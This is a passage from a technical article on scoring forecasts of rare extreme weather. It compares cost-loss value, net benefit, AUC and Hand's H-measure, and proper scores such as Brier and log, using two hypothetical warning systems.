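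Users with very low ratios are hard to help. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) calculates value the way the developers of GenCast, Google DeepMind's AI ensemble, did. The models it tested provided little or no value for rain and wind extremes when the ratio was below 0.01. Such a user should skip protection only when the risk is below 1%, and a count of 50 members is too coarse to identify risks that low.

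Users with low cost-loss ratios benefit most from larger ensembles. In an idealised calculation for an event with a base rate of 1%, Richardson gave most of the weight to these users and found potential benefits from ensembles of several hundred members. When all ratios counted equally, increasing the ensemble beyond 30 to 50 members added little.

A forecast can have a high ROC skill score even if it benefits few users. In Richardson's example, the event is more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which has a base rate of about 2%. The ensemble's ROC skill score was 0.65 and its peak value was about 0.6, but the value was concentrated among users with low cost-loss ratios. The Brier skill score, which averages over users with every possible ratio, was only 0.06.

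Value curves for ensembles also tend to be optimistic, because they usually assume that each user picks the best threshold in hindsight. CAWCR's *Cost/loss model and the relative value*, a guide from an Australian research centre, calls the result potential value. A real user has to choose the threshold from past forecasts, so the actual value may be lower if conditions change or the past sample is too small.

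### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers use almost the same calculation to judge whether a test or risk score should guide treatment. In 2006 Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, which plots net benefit against the risk at which a doctor or patient would choose to treat. With that risk as r,

net benefit = pH − (1 − p)F × r/(1 − r).

Net benefit counts hits and subtracts false alarms, with a weight set by the treatment threshold. At a threshold of 10%, each false alarm counts as one-ninth of a hit. System A's 60 hits and 60 false alarms are therefore equivalent to 60 − 60/9 ≈ 53 hits with no false alarms. System B's 90 hits and 1,980 false alarms give 90 − 1,980/9 = −130. Dividing by the 10,000 days gives a net benefit of 0.0053 for A and −0.013 for B.

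Flores and colleagues show that net benefit equals p − regret/(1 − r), so for a given base rate p and cost-loss ratio r, it ranks forecasts in the same order as regret. When r is at least p, dividing net benefit by p gives relative economic value, which is 0.53 for A and −1.30 for B.

A decision curve plot usually includes a line for treating everyone, which corresponds to always acting, and a line at zero for treating no one, which corresponds to never acting. Relative economic value is the share of the possible saving achieved at each ratio, while net benefit is the gain per case in units of hits. Because of this difference in scale, the value curve for a rare event can be high while the decision curve barely rises above zero.

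### Partial protection, risk aversion and limited capacity

Protection rarely prevents the whole loss. Cooling centres may reduce deaths in a heatwave, but some people will still die. Richardson shows that the same formulas work if r is the cost of acting divided by the part of the loss that acting prevents. If protection costs 1 and reduces a loss of 10 to 4, r is 1/6, so the threshold for acting rises from 10% to about 17%.

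Richardson replaces monetary costs with utilities, numbers that express how much the user prefers one outcome to another, so the method can also cover deaths or political damage. The user compares paying for protection with accepting a stated risk of the worst outcome, and names the risk at which the two seem equally bad. That risk is the decision threshold. A risk-averse user will name a threshold below the financial ratio, because a large loss does more harm than its average cost suggests. However, people may give unreliable answers to questions about very small probabilities.

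The model also assumes that each day's decision is independent. That fails if a city can afford to open its cooling centres on only ten days a year, because opening them today leaves nine days for the rest of the summer. When capacity is limited in this way, Flores and colleagues recommend measuring precision among the K highest-ranked cases, where K is the number the user can act on. This measure is harder to apply to weather forecasts, because a city can't rank the summer's days until the summer is over, whereas a hospital can rank a list of patients before deciding whom to treat.

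### Losses over a whole season

Minimising the average expense suits a user who can absorb a bad month. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers users who can't. The example has 30 daily forecasts, an average of one event a month, a loss of 1 and a protection cost of 0.1. The user chooses a point on an ROC curve of fixed shape.

The average total loss is lowest at a false alarm rate of 0.08. Stephenson also calculates Value-at-Risk, here the total loss that the user would exceed in no more than one month in 100. Value-at-Risk is lowest at a false alarm rate of 0.23. The table gives the losses that follow from Stephenson's assumptions.

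| Policy | Hit rate | Average monthly loss | Loss in a 1-in-100 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| False alarm rate 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 3.2 |
| False alarm rate 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 2.8 |
| Act every day | 1 | 3.00 | 3.0 |

Moving from the second policy to the third raises the average number of warnings from about three a month to more than seven. The change makes the worst months less severe but uses up nearly all the average saving. That could be sensible for a small farm that three losses in a month would ruin, but a national insurer would have little reason to do it. Two users with the same cost-loss ratio can therefore need different decision thresholds.

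The difference matters more for rare events because their total losses vary more relative to their average. When protection costs are a small part of the total loss and the user expects one event over the period, the standard deviation of the total loss is about as large as its average. Stephenson assumes that events are independent, but hot days come in runs, which generally increases the variation and makes extreme totals even more important.

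Stephenson also considers events that become ever rarer while r stays above some minimum. A forecast beats never acting only if it gives fewer than H/r warnings per event. Hit rates usually fall towards zero for the rarest events, so this limit does too, and warnings must eventually be much rarer than the events.

When forecasts are good and protection is cheap, the forecasts can stay worth using even for very rare events. A forecast with as many warnings as events has a precision equal to its hit rate, so it is worth using as long as the hit rate exceeds r. If the hit rate of the Met Office's rain forecasts for Eskdalemuir kept falling as p^0.21, it would reach 0.1 at a base rate p of about one in 58,000, or one six-hour period in 40 years. The hit rate of persistence forecasts, which fell as p^0.48, would reach 0.1 at a base rate of about one in 120.

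The cost-loss ratio may also change with the event threshold. Stephenson notes that more extreme weather can do more damage where it strikes but affect a smaller area, so the total loss could rise or fall. *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026), a study of forecasts of magnetic disturbances near the poles, shows that forecasts can become less valuable as events become rarer when users' ratios stay fixed. As the event threshold rose, the value curves moved down and the forecasts were useful to a narrower range of users.

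### Compounding losses and lost trust

In a 2026 World Bank working paper, *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes*, Olivetti, Messori and colleagues object that the standard model gives every miss the same cost. Missing a heatwave may do more harm if hospitals are still full from an earlier one. They propose penalties that grow when a forecast misses several events in a row, and further penalties for repeated false alarms, which make users less willing to respond. Their framework also lets the cost-loss ratio vary.

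Under such penalties, the order of the errors matters, so a two-by-two table no longer contains enough information to calculate the total. Suppose each of System A's 40 misses carries a penalty of 10, or 20 if it immediately follows another miss. The penalties for misses add up to 400 if all the misses are isolated and 600 if they come in 20 pairs, so pairing them raises A's total penalty from 520 to 720. The hit rate, the false alarm rate and AUC are the same in both cases.

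Olivetti and colleagues used the framework to compare ECMWF's physics-based model, HRES, with its machine-learning model, AIFS. In some cities in southern Europe, HRES correctly forecast more of the extremes and was the better choice when protection was cheap. AIFS had a lower false alarm rate and was better when protection cost more. The hypothetical Systems B and A showed the same trade-off.

Devdiscourse's *AI and Traditional Forecasts Deliver Different Economic Benefits, Study Finds*, a news summary of the paper, reports that the comparison covered six cities in Asia and six in southern Europe, with penalties that doubled or quadrupled after repeated errors. For temperature, AIFS often had higher value in Bangkok and Mumbai, while HRES did better in Rome and Athens. Wind forecasts were generally worth less and sometimes had little or no value when the penalties grew quickly.

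The results for individual cities are based on little data. According to the data list in the *Reproducibility package for Assessing The Real-World Economic Value Of Weather Forecasts* (2026), the forecasts were for five days ahead and covered about a year from March 2024, with two forecast times a day. An event with a base rate of 5% would occur about 37 times in that record, and many of those cases would belong to the same hot spells. The penalties are also assumptions about how damage and trust behave. The finding that value depends heavily on the penalties is more secure than the ranking in any one city.

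Compounding misses are a reason to warn at lower probabilities, while loss of trust is a reason to wait for higher ones. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith calculated how much loss of trust could raise the best warning threshold. In their simplest case, the share of people who respond equals the threshold, so only 10% respond if the service warns at a 10% risk. The best threshold is then about 58%, even when acting costs almost nothing. This is close to the 60% threshold they give for the UK's severe weather warnings.

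The 58% figure doesn't apply directly to rare events. Its formula implies that forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but for a rare event nearly all of them are close to zero. With the invented forecast used above and a base rate of 1%, the same assumption about trust gives a best threshold of about 29%, which is still far above the cost-loss ratio. At that threshold, people would be both warned and willing to respond in fewer than 6% of events. Such a service might gain more from improving trust than from adjusting its threshold.

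### Preparing for heat and cold

Public health agencies can also vary what they do at each level of risk. In *Global predictability of temperature extremes* (2018), Coughlan de Perez, van Aalst and colleagues mapped where plans for heatwaves and cold spells could work. They defined a heatwave as two consecutive days on which both the maximum and the minimum temperature exceeded their local 95th percentiles. They used AUC to test forecasts from ECMWF and the US agency NOAA three and ten days ahead, and found that almost 5 billion people live in places where heatwaves or cold spells are seasonal and predictable.

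AUC was a reasonable choice for a global map, because nobody knows the costs of protection in every district. The maps were also very similar when Coughlan de Perez and colleagues scored the ensemble average with SEDI and the false alarm ratio instead. The maps may understate predictability, since both ensembles had only 11 members and many days must have tied at zero. But a high AUC in a district doesn't show that a particular protective measure is worth its cost there.

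The cost-loss model helps to identify which measures are worth keeping in place all season and which should depend on a forecast. Suppose all of a city's extreme days fall in one 90-day season. An annual base rate of 1% then becomes about 4% within the season. If a measure has a cost-loss ratio below 0.04, keeping it in place all season is cheaper than never using it, even without a forecast. This is useful where forecasts are poor or a local agency can't run a warning system. Measures with higher ratios need a forecast to be worthwhile.

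Coughlan de Perez and colleagues list actions for heatwaves that include supplying drinking water, opening cooling shelters and visiting isolated people. Each action may have its own cost-loss ratio, and so its own decision threshold. If the ratio were 0.01 for visits and 0.2 for shelters, and each measure prevented a separate part of the harm, a city with both example systems should use B to decide when to visit people and A to decide when to open shelters.

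## The cost weights hidden inside AUC

A city can use B to plan visits and A to open shelters without deciding which system is better overall. But AUC ranks B higher, which implies some weighting of users with low cost-loss ratios against users with higher ones. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, worked out where those weights come from and concluded that AUC is an "incoherent" way to compare forecasts.

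### Hand's argument

The argument has five premises, given here in terms of regret, the expected expense beyond that of a perfect forecast.

1. Each user acts at the decision threshold that minimises their regret, and the best threshold depends on their cost-loss ratio.
2. If nobody knows the users' ratios, it is reasonable to score a forecast by its average regret over many ratios, with weights for how likely or important each ratio is.
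3. AUC is an average of this kind, with weights that come from the forecast's own probabilities.
4. Different forecasts issue different probabilities, so AUC gives them different weights.
5. How bad a miss is compared with a false alarm depends on the event and the people it affects, and not on which forecast they use.

AUC therefore scores competing forecasts by different standards. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then calling the one with the larger number taller.

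The third premise is the surprising one, but it is a mathematical result. For calibrated forecasts, Flores and colleagues write it as

AUC = 1 − E[R(s)] / (2p(1 − p)),

where p is the base rate, s is the probability issued on a randomly chosen day, and R(s) is the regret of a user whose cost-loss ratio equals s.

The proof averages the two parts of R(s) separately. The false-alarm part is s times the share of all days that are false alarms at that user's threshold, and the miss part is 1 − s times the share that are misses. Because the forecast is calibrated, s is also the chance that the randomly chosen day is an event. Averaged over all days, the false-alarm part is therefore the chance that that day is an event and a second random day is a non-event with a higher forecast, which is p(1 − p)(1 − AUC). The miss part averages to the chance that the first day is a non-event and the second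 is an event with a lower forecast, which has the same value. Tied pairs enter only one of the two parts, so they count as half. The sum is 2p(1 − p)(1 − AUC).

If a forecast isn't calibrated, the identity applies to its recalibrated probabilities, because recalibration that preserves the ranking of the days leaves AUC unchanged. If the ROC curve isn't concave, the identity holds for the area under its concave hull.

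### The weights for the two systems

Systems A and B each issue only two probabilities, so AUC measures each system's regret at two cost-loss ratios. The regrets below are totals for 10,000 days, in units of one loss.

| | Cost-loss ratio | Weight | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, unflagged days | 0.4% | 98.8% | 40.1 |
| System A, flagged days | 50% | 1.2% | 50.0 |
| System B, unflagged days | 0.13% | 79.3% | 12.5 |
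| System B, flagged days | 4.3% | 20.7% | 95.7 |

The weighted averages are 40.2 for A and 29.7 for B. Scaled to 10,000 days, 2p(1 − p) is 198, so the identity gives AUCs of 1 − 40.2/198 = 0.797 for A and 1 − 29.7/198 = 0.85 for B.

Using the same weights for both systems shows how much the choice matters.

| Average regret | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from A's probabilities | 40.2 | 18.4 |
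| Weights from B's probabilities | 18.4 | 29.7 |

B is better with A's weights, and A is better with B's weights. AUC compares 40.2 with 29.7, two numbers from different rows. (The two values of 18.4 are equal because the formula is symmetric when both forecasts are calibrated.)

The incoherence can lead to a wrong choice only when the ROC curves cross. If one curve dominates the other, AUC and any shared set of weights both favour the dominant forecast. Hand expects crossing to be common because developers usually compare models of similar quality. He cites a 1998 study in which one classifier dominated the others on only one of ten data sets.

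For rare events, AUC also puts most of its weight on low cost-loss ratios, because most forecast probabilities are low. Calibrated probabilities average to the base rate, so if 1% of days are extreme, at most a fifth of days can have a probability of 5% or more. The share is usually much smaller. It is 1.2% for A, zero for B and about 4% for the invented forecast with an AUC of 0.921. Nearly all of A's weight is at 0.4%, while the published cost-loss ratios in Richardson's list run from 1% to 12.5%. If the event became rarer, the weights would move to still lower ratios, even if no user's costs had changed.

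The same problem arises if we describe users by their probability thresholds instead of their costs. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate ...*, showed that AUC is also a linear function of the average share of correct forecasts when the decision threshold is drawn at random from the forecast's own probabilities. Comparing two forecasts by AUC can therefore mean assuming that users are likely to use a 50% threshold with one forecast and never with the other.

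### Fixing the weights

Hand's remedy is the H-measure, which uses one set of weights for every forecast:

H-measure = 1 − L / L₀.

L is the forecast's average regret under the chosen weights, and L₀ is the average regret of a user who knows only the base rate. The H-measure is 0 for a forecast without discrimination and 1 for a perfect one. If all the weight is on a single cost-loss ratio, the H-measure equals relative economic value at that ratio.

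Hand recommended that researchers choose weights to suit their problem and also report the score with standard weights, so that others can compare results. The first standard was the Beta(2, 2) distribution, which is symmetric and peaks at a cost ratio of 50%. Hand called this choice arbitrary but less worrying than weights that change with the forecast.

A cost weighting that peaks at 50% is poorly suited to rare events. Researchers working with base rates of 2.4% and 0.032% asked for an alternative. In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) proposed Beta(1 + p, 2 − p), which peaks at the base rate p. They reasoned that missing a rare case usually costs more than a false alarm. In card fraud, for example, checking a legitimate payment may take a phone call, while missing a fraudulent one may cost thousands of dollars.

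At a base rate of 1%, the new default peaks at a ratio of 1%, but its average is about 34%, so much of its weight lies on higher ratios. Hand and Anagnostopoulos also give a formula for users who have their own best guess at the ratio, with a parameter k that narrows the distribution around that guess. The third row below uses a guess of 1% with k = 102.

| Weights | Average ratio | Weight above 5% | H-measure, A | H-measure, B |
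|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 2) | 50% | 99% | 0.22 | 0.003 |
| Beta(1.01, 1.99), the newer default | 34% | 90% | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Beta(2, 100), a narrower peak at 1% | 2% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| All weight at 1% | 1% | 0 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

Both defaults put A far ahead, which is right for most of the ratios in Richardson's list. But they would mislead a health service that is mainly deciding on visits with a ratio of 1%, for which B is better. AUC gives nearly all its weight to ratios below 5%, while the newer default gives about 90% to ratios above 5%. Fixing the weights makes the comparison fair, but they may still not be relevant to the people using the forecast.

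Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, make a similar complaint. They show that the H-measure is a variant of an older score, the area under the cost curve, which combines the cost-loss ratio r and the base rate into one quantity:

z = r(1 − p) / [r(1 − p) + (1 − r)p].

The older score gives every value of z the same weight. Since z is 0.5 when the cost-loss ratio r equals the base rate p, half of the weight falls on ratios below the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, about 16% of the weight falls on ratios above 5%. The area is 0.146 for A and 0.126 for B, and lower is better, so B ranks higher on this score. The H-measure also uses one rule for all forecasts, but it ranks A higher.

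Hand's tests show that AUC and the H-measure can disagree on real data too. Using a small set of bank customers, Hand built two models to predict which customers would be good or bad risks. The second model had a higher AUC than the first (0.591 against 0.567) but a lower H-measure (0.035 against 0.038). Both models were barely better than chance and Hand gave no margins of error, so the example doesn't show how often such reversals matter. In *Selecting a classification performance measure*, Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) caution that both AUC and the H-measure may rank classifiers differently from how they perform at the threshold, or narrow range of thresholds, that people end up using.

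### Other ways of setting the threshold

The main reply to Hand rejects the assumption that users always act at their best threshold. Flach and colleagues call this too optimistic. Many users have never seen a ROC curve, and the best threshold on past data may be wrong for new data. They suppose instead that the user picks a past case at random and uses its forecast value as the threshold, whatever the costs. If every cost-loss ratio from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then

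average regret = p(1 − p)(1 − AUC) + [p² + (1 − p)²] / 4.

This is a linear function of AUC, and the weights on the cost-loss ratios are the same for every forecast, so Hand's criticism that AUC is incoherent doesn't apply.

Such a user would do very badly with a rare event. Someone who takes the threshold from a random day warns on about half of all days. At a base rate of 1%, the average regret over 10,000 days would be 2,471 losses with System A and 2,465 with System B, compared with 50 for never acting. Even a perfect forecast would give 2,451, because nearly all of the regret comes from the way the user sets the threshold.

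A related rule in Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri's *Technical Note* (2011) does take costs into account. The user warns on a share of cases equal to the relative cost of a miss, 1 − r. Average regret is again linear in AUC. But a user with a cost-loss ratio of 10% would warn on 90% of days, which makes little sense when 1% of them are extreme. Average regret over the 10,000 days would be 1,637 losses for A and 1,632 for B. The paper shows that the rule often picks a poor threshold, even for a perfect ranking.

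As these replies suggest, a score measures a forecast together with a rule for using it. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) illustrates this with two models tested on the same data. Naive Bayes, a simple probability model, ranked the cases better, but a decision tree had the better (lower) Brier score. The paper gives the models' average loss under three such rules, with all relative costs equally likely.

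| | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Loss with the threshold fixed at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Loss with the threshold set from costs, taking probabilities at face value | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Loss with the share of positive predictions set from costs | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The decision tree did better under the two rules that used the probabilities, but naive Bayes had the lowest loss of all under the rule that used only the ranking. The naive Bayes probabilities were poor, so a user did better by ignoring them.

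The two sides agree on the algebra but disagree about how people turn a forecast into a decision. Hand's account fits a grower or a road authority that knows its costs and acts when the probability is high enough. Each day's decision then depends on that day's risk, and AUC gives weight to cost-loss ratios unrelated to the user's. The account fits less well when people can't act on every case that warrants action.

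### A limited budget

Suppose a health agency has a fixed number of mobile cooling units and sends them to the neighbourhoods with the highest forecast risk. The number of units then determines the risk threshold for receiving one. A neighbourhood with a 30% risk may get a unit on a mild day but not on a hot one, because other neighbourhoods' risks also affect who gets a unit. Two forecasts may also reasonably have different probability thresholds for the same number of units.

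Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that AUC is coherent in this setting. If the agency can treat some share of all cases, and every share from none to all is equally likely, then

average hit rate = p/2 + (1 − p) × AUC.

Suppose the 10,000 cases are neighbourhoods on a single day, and 100 of them will become dangerously hot. Averaged over every possible number of units, A would reach about 79 of the 100 and B about 85. So choosing by AUC gives the right system for an agency that has no idea how many units it will have.

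No real agency is that uncertain. As Hand and Anagnostopoulos point out, this treats a budget for almost everyone as just as likely as a budget for almost no one. If the agency expects anywhere from zero to 500 units, A would reach about 53 of the dangerously hot neighbourhoods on average and B about 11. (B would do better if it could rank the neighbourhoods it flags.)

When the budget K is known, the calculation no longer depends on costs. Flores and colleagues show that the total regret, in units of one loss, is

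rK + (1 − r) × events − hits.

Only the number of hits depends on the forecast, so the forecast that puts the most events in its top K is best at every cost-loss ratio r. A precise estimate of r would help to decide how many units to buy, but isn't needed to choose between forecasts.

Several weather decisions have roughly this form. A city might send a few pumps to the streets most likely to flood, a power company might station repair crews before a storm, or volunteers might have time to phone only some of the isolated residents on a list. In each case, someone can compare all the candidates before committing resources. Choosing which days of a summer to act on usually doesn't have this form, because the days can't all be compared in advance. Public heat warnings don't have it either, because warning one more district doesn't use up a scarce supply.

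Even for cooling units, the usual AUC may compare the wrong pairs. A dispatcher chooses between neighbourhoods on the same day, but an AUC pooled over a summer also compares a neighbourhood in June with another in August. A forecast can score well on those pairs just by giving higher probabilities in hot weeks, which doesn't help the dispatcher decide where to send units tomorrow. Calculating AUC separately for each day and averaging the results would fit the decision better. The average would have to leave out days when every neighbourhood is dangerously hot, or none is, because those days provide no pairs.

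### Partial AUC

Partial AUC is the area under part of the ROC curve, usually the part with low false alarm rates. Dividing this area by the width of that part gives the average hit rate within it. For false alarm rates up to 0.05, the average is 0.57 for System A and 0.11 for System B. B overtakes A only if the range extends beyond about 0.38, where thresholds produce more than 3,700 false alarms in 10,000 days. B's lead in AUC therefore depends on thresholds that hardly any user would want.

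A partial area can also cover only high hit rates, which suits a service that must catch nearly every event. For hit rates of 0.9 or more, the average false alarm rate is 0.60 for B and 0.88 for A, so B is better. Both kinds of partial area improve on the full area for users who know which part of the curve they need.

But the same limit on the false alarm rate sets a different limit on the cost-loss ratio for each system. At a false alarm rate of 0.05, the slope of A's curve corresponds to a ratio of 0.4% and the slope of B's curve to 4.3%. The same range of false alarm rates therefore represents users with different cost-loss ratios under the two systems, which is Hand's objection again.

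Flores and colleagues limited the range of probabilities instead. For calibrated forecasts, they derived a version of partial AUC that covers only cost-loss ratios within a chosen range. They concluded that Hand's criticisms remain, because the weights inside the range still come from the forecast's own probabilities. The two example systems show the problem for ratios between 1% and 10%, where all of B's weight falls on 4.3%. A never issues a probability in that range, so it has no score, although its flags are useful to every user whose ratio falls there.

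Partial AUC works better for limited budgets. Hand and Anagnostopoulos note that whether it is coherent depends on how the analyst chooses the range and how users set thresholds within it. A limit on the share of cases treated is the same for every forecast. For rare events, that share is close to the false alarm rate, because nearly all cases are non-events. At a base rate of 1%, a false alarm rate of 0.05 means treating between 5% and 6% of cases, whatever the hit rate. An agency that expects to have units for at most 5% of neighbourhoods could therefore use partial AUC up to a false alarm rate of 0.05 with little error. However, averaging the hit rate over its likely budgets would be just as easy and would need no approximation.

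## Scores that average over a chosen range of users

Users who can act whenever the risk is high enough need a score whose weights on cost-loss ratios stay the same from one forecast to another. The H-measure has such weights, but it assumes that users have already corrected the forecast probabilities. Proper scoring rules also have fixed weights, but they score the probabilities as issued. The best known is the Brier score (1950).

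### What makes a score proper

A scoring rule sets a penalty for each stated probability once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters can expect the lowest penalty by stating the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if stating any other probability has a higher expected penalty.

Some natural penalties fail this test. Suppose a forecaster believes that the risk of extreme heat is 20%, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability s and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 otherwise). The expected penalty is 0.2(1 − s) + 0.8s = 0.2 + 0.6s, which is lowest when s is zero, so the forecaster would do best to state 0% despite believing the risk is 20%. With rare events, this penalty would favour a forecast of 0% on almost every day.

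The Brier score removes the incentive by squaring the difference. If the forecaster believes the probability is q, the expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (s − q)², which is lowest when s equals q. The other common strictly proper rule is the log score, also called log loss, which is −ln s if the event happens and −ln(1 − s) if it doesn't.

### Proper scores as averages of regret

Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966, and Schervish in 1989, showed that every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of regret over cost-loss ratios, apart from some technical exceptions. The Brier score shows how this works. Suppose each user acts when the stated probability s is above their own ratio r. On a day without the event, every user with a ratio below s acts needlessly and has a regret of r. On a day with the event, every user with a higher ratio fails to act and has a regret of 1 − r.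 Adding up the regrets with equal weight on every ratio from 0 to 1 gives

no event: ∫₀ˢ r dr = s²/2

event: ∫ₛ¹ (1 − r) dr = (1 − s)²/2.

Both results are half the squared error. If R(r) is the average daily regret of users with ratio r, then

Brier score = 2 ∫₀¹ R(r) dr.

Papers differ on the factor of 2. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) leaves it out of the regret, so the area under the regret curve is half the Brier score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) doubles the regret at each ratio, so the area equals the Brier score. Flores and colleagues state the result without the 2, although the proof in their appendix produces it. The factor never changes a ranking, but converting a Brier score into losses requires halving the score.

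Other proper scores use other weights. An honest probability leads each user to the best decision given what the forecaster knows, so it gives the lowest expected weighted average for any choice of weights. If every range of ratios has some weight, the score is strictly proper.

The log score weights each ratio by 1/(r(1 − r)), which spreads the weight evenly over the log odds of r. Ratios from 0.1% to 1% get slightly more weight in total than ratios from 10% to 50%. Under the Brier score, the higher range gets 44 times as much weight as the lower one.

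*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) gives an example of this for small risks. The true chance of an event is 10%, and one model forecasts 0% while another forecasts 25%. The expected Brier score is 0.1 for the first model and 0.1125 for the second, so the model that rules out the event scores better. Users with ratios below 10% make the wrong decision if they follow the 0% forecast, while the 25% forecast has the same effect over a wider range, from 10% to 25%. The log score ranks the 25% forecast higher, because a forecast of 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event happens.

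That infinite penalty is also the main objection to the log score. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who found it unacceptable to insist that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously". They also report that the Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts of solar flares had an infinite average log score but a better Brier score than rival forecasts from Trinity College Dublin. With raw ensemble counts, if none of 50 members exceeds the event threshold and the event happens, the average log score is infinite, however good the other forecasts were.

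Selten's objection is weaker for rare events with severe consequences. An unflagged day has a risk of 0.4% under System A and 0.13% under System B, and a health service with a very low cost-loss ratio might visit people at the higher risk but not at the lower one.

### Scoring the two systems

The table gives scores for both systems, calculated with the probabilities from their own records (50% and 0.4% for A, 4.3% and 0.13% for B). Lower scores are better, and the skill columns give the proportional improvement over climatology.

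| | Brier score | Brier skill | Log score | Log skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology, 1% every day | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.056 | 0 |
| System A | 0.0070 | 0.29 | 0.034 | 0.39 |
| System B | 0.0096 | 0.03 | 0.045 | 0.20 |

Both scores rank A above B, while AUC ranks B above A. The reversal comes from the weights, not from calibration, because both sets of probabilities are calibrated on these days. B has lower regret than A only for ratios between 0.13% and 1.5%. The Brier score gives those ratios little more than 1% of its weight, whereas AUC gives most of its weight to ratios below 1%.

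The raw Brier scores are all close to zero because the event is rare, and even climatology scores 0.0099. Hoessly therefore advises comparing Brier scores only within the same population. Scores of 0.0099 for heat in one city and 0.09 for rain in another do not show which forecast is better.

Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of A and B again. The next table gives the average regret over different ranges of ratios, totaled over 10,000 days and measured in units of one loss.

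| Cost-loss ratios counted | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100%, equal weights | 34.9 | 48.0 |
| 5% to 50%, equal weights | 45.5 | 72.5 |
| 1% to 12.5%, equal weights | 41.4 | 83.2 |
| 0.2% to 4%, equal weights | 39.9 | 51.4 |
| 0.2% to 4%, equal weights in log odds | 37.6 | 35.2 |
| 0.2% to 1.5%, equal weights | 38.6 | 26.7 |

The first row is half the Brier score, and the third covers the published ratios in Richardson's list. The fourth and fifth rows cover the same users, but the better system differs between them. When a range spans more than a factor of ten, the ranking may depend on more than the range's limits.

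### Murphy diagrams

Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting regret against the cost-loss ratio, which avoids choosing weights. They call the plot a Murphy diagram, after Allan Murphy, who drew similar ones in the 1970s. If one forecast's curve is never above another's, it is at least as good under every proper score, because every proper score is a weighted average of these regrets.

The curves for Systems A and B coincide below a ratio of 0.13%, where everyone should act every day, and above 50%, where nobody should act. B's curve is lower from 0.13% to 1.5%, and A's is lower from 1.5% to 50%. With the Brier score's equal weights, the area between the curves where A's is lower is about 85 times the area where B's is lower. With the log score's weights, it is less than five times as large.

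*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) applies the diagram to next-day thunderstorm forecasts and marks two decision thresholds, 9.5% and 29.5%. A reader who acts at one of these thresholds can compare the heights of the curves there and ignore the rest of the plot.

One forecaster may rarely do better than another at every ratio. Ehm and colleagues drew the curves for ten artificial forecasters who each gave probabilities for 21 events, and one forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs. They also compared US recession forecasts from a survey of professional forecasters with those from a statistical model. Over 186 quarters, the survey's curve was lower at every ratio, but the 95% confidence bands for the difference excluded zero only at small ratios, so part of the survey's lead may be due to chance.

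Dimitriadis and colleagues proved that the Murphy curves of two calibrated forecasts cross as many times as their ROC curves. The curves for A and B cross once in each diagram. The Murphy diagram makes it easier to choose between A and B because its horizontal axis shows which users are on each side of the crossing.

The two diagrams can differ when forecasts are not calibrated. Halving System A's probabilities leaves its ROC curve unchanged, but its Murphy curve rises for ratios between 25% and 50% and between 0.2% and 0.4%. Users in the first range no longer act on flags, although they should, and those in the second no longer act every day. Other users' decisions do not change.

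Dimitriadis and colleagues also split the average score into three parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the score of a constant forecast equal to the base rate. Miscalibration is how much recalibrating the forecast would improve its score, and discrimination is how much the recalibrated forecast improves on the constant one. For A with halved probabilities, the Brier score is 0.0008 − 0.0029 + 0.0099 ≈ 0.0077. Discrimination depends only on the order of the forecasts, as AUC does, and Dimitriadis and colleagues suggest it as an alternative to AUC. It is 0.0029 for A and 0.0003 for B, so this measure and AUC can disagree about which system discriminates better.

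The split is useful to someone who can recalibrate a forecast before using it. In the solar-flare data, the Korean forecasts had a Brier score of 0.184 and the Dublin forecasts 0.193. The Dublin forecasts had more miscalibration (0.034 against 0.007) but also more discrimination (0.052 against 0.035). After recalibration, the Dublin forecasts would score about 0.16 and the Korean forecasts about 0.18. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the recalibration used the same cases as the scoring.

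### The dispute over implausible users

The Brier score weights all users equally, including users whom nobody expects to exist. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) base their criticism of the score on this in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. In their main example, surgeons must decide whether to remove lymph nodes to which a cancer may have spread. The cancer has spread in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless, while missing the spread leads to a recurrence, so surgeons might operate once the risk of spread reaches 5%. At that threshold, a miss counts as much as 19 unnecessary operations.

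| | Sensitive test | Specific test |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 95% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 50% | 5% |
| Brier score, results read as 0% or 100% | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Brier score, results read as calibrated risks | 0.139 | 0.117 |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.169 | 0.098 |
| Net benefit at a 20% threshold | 0.090 | 0.090 |

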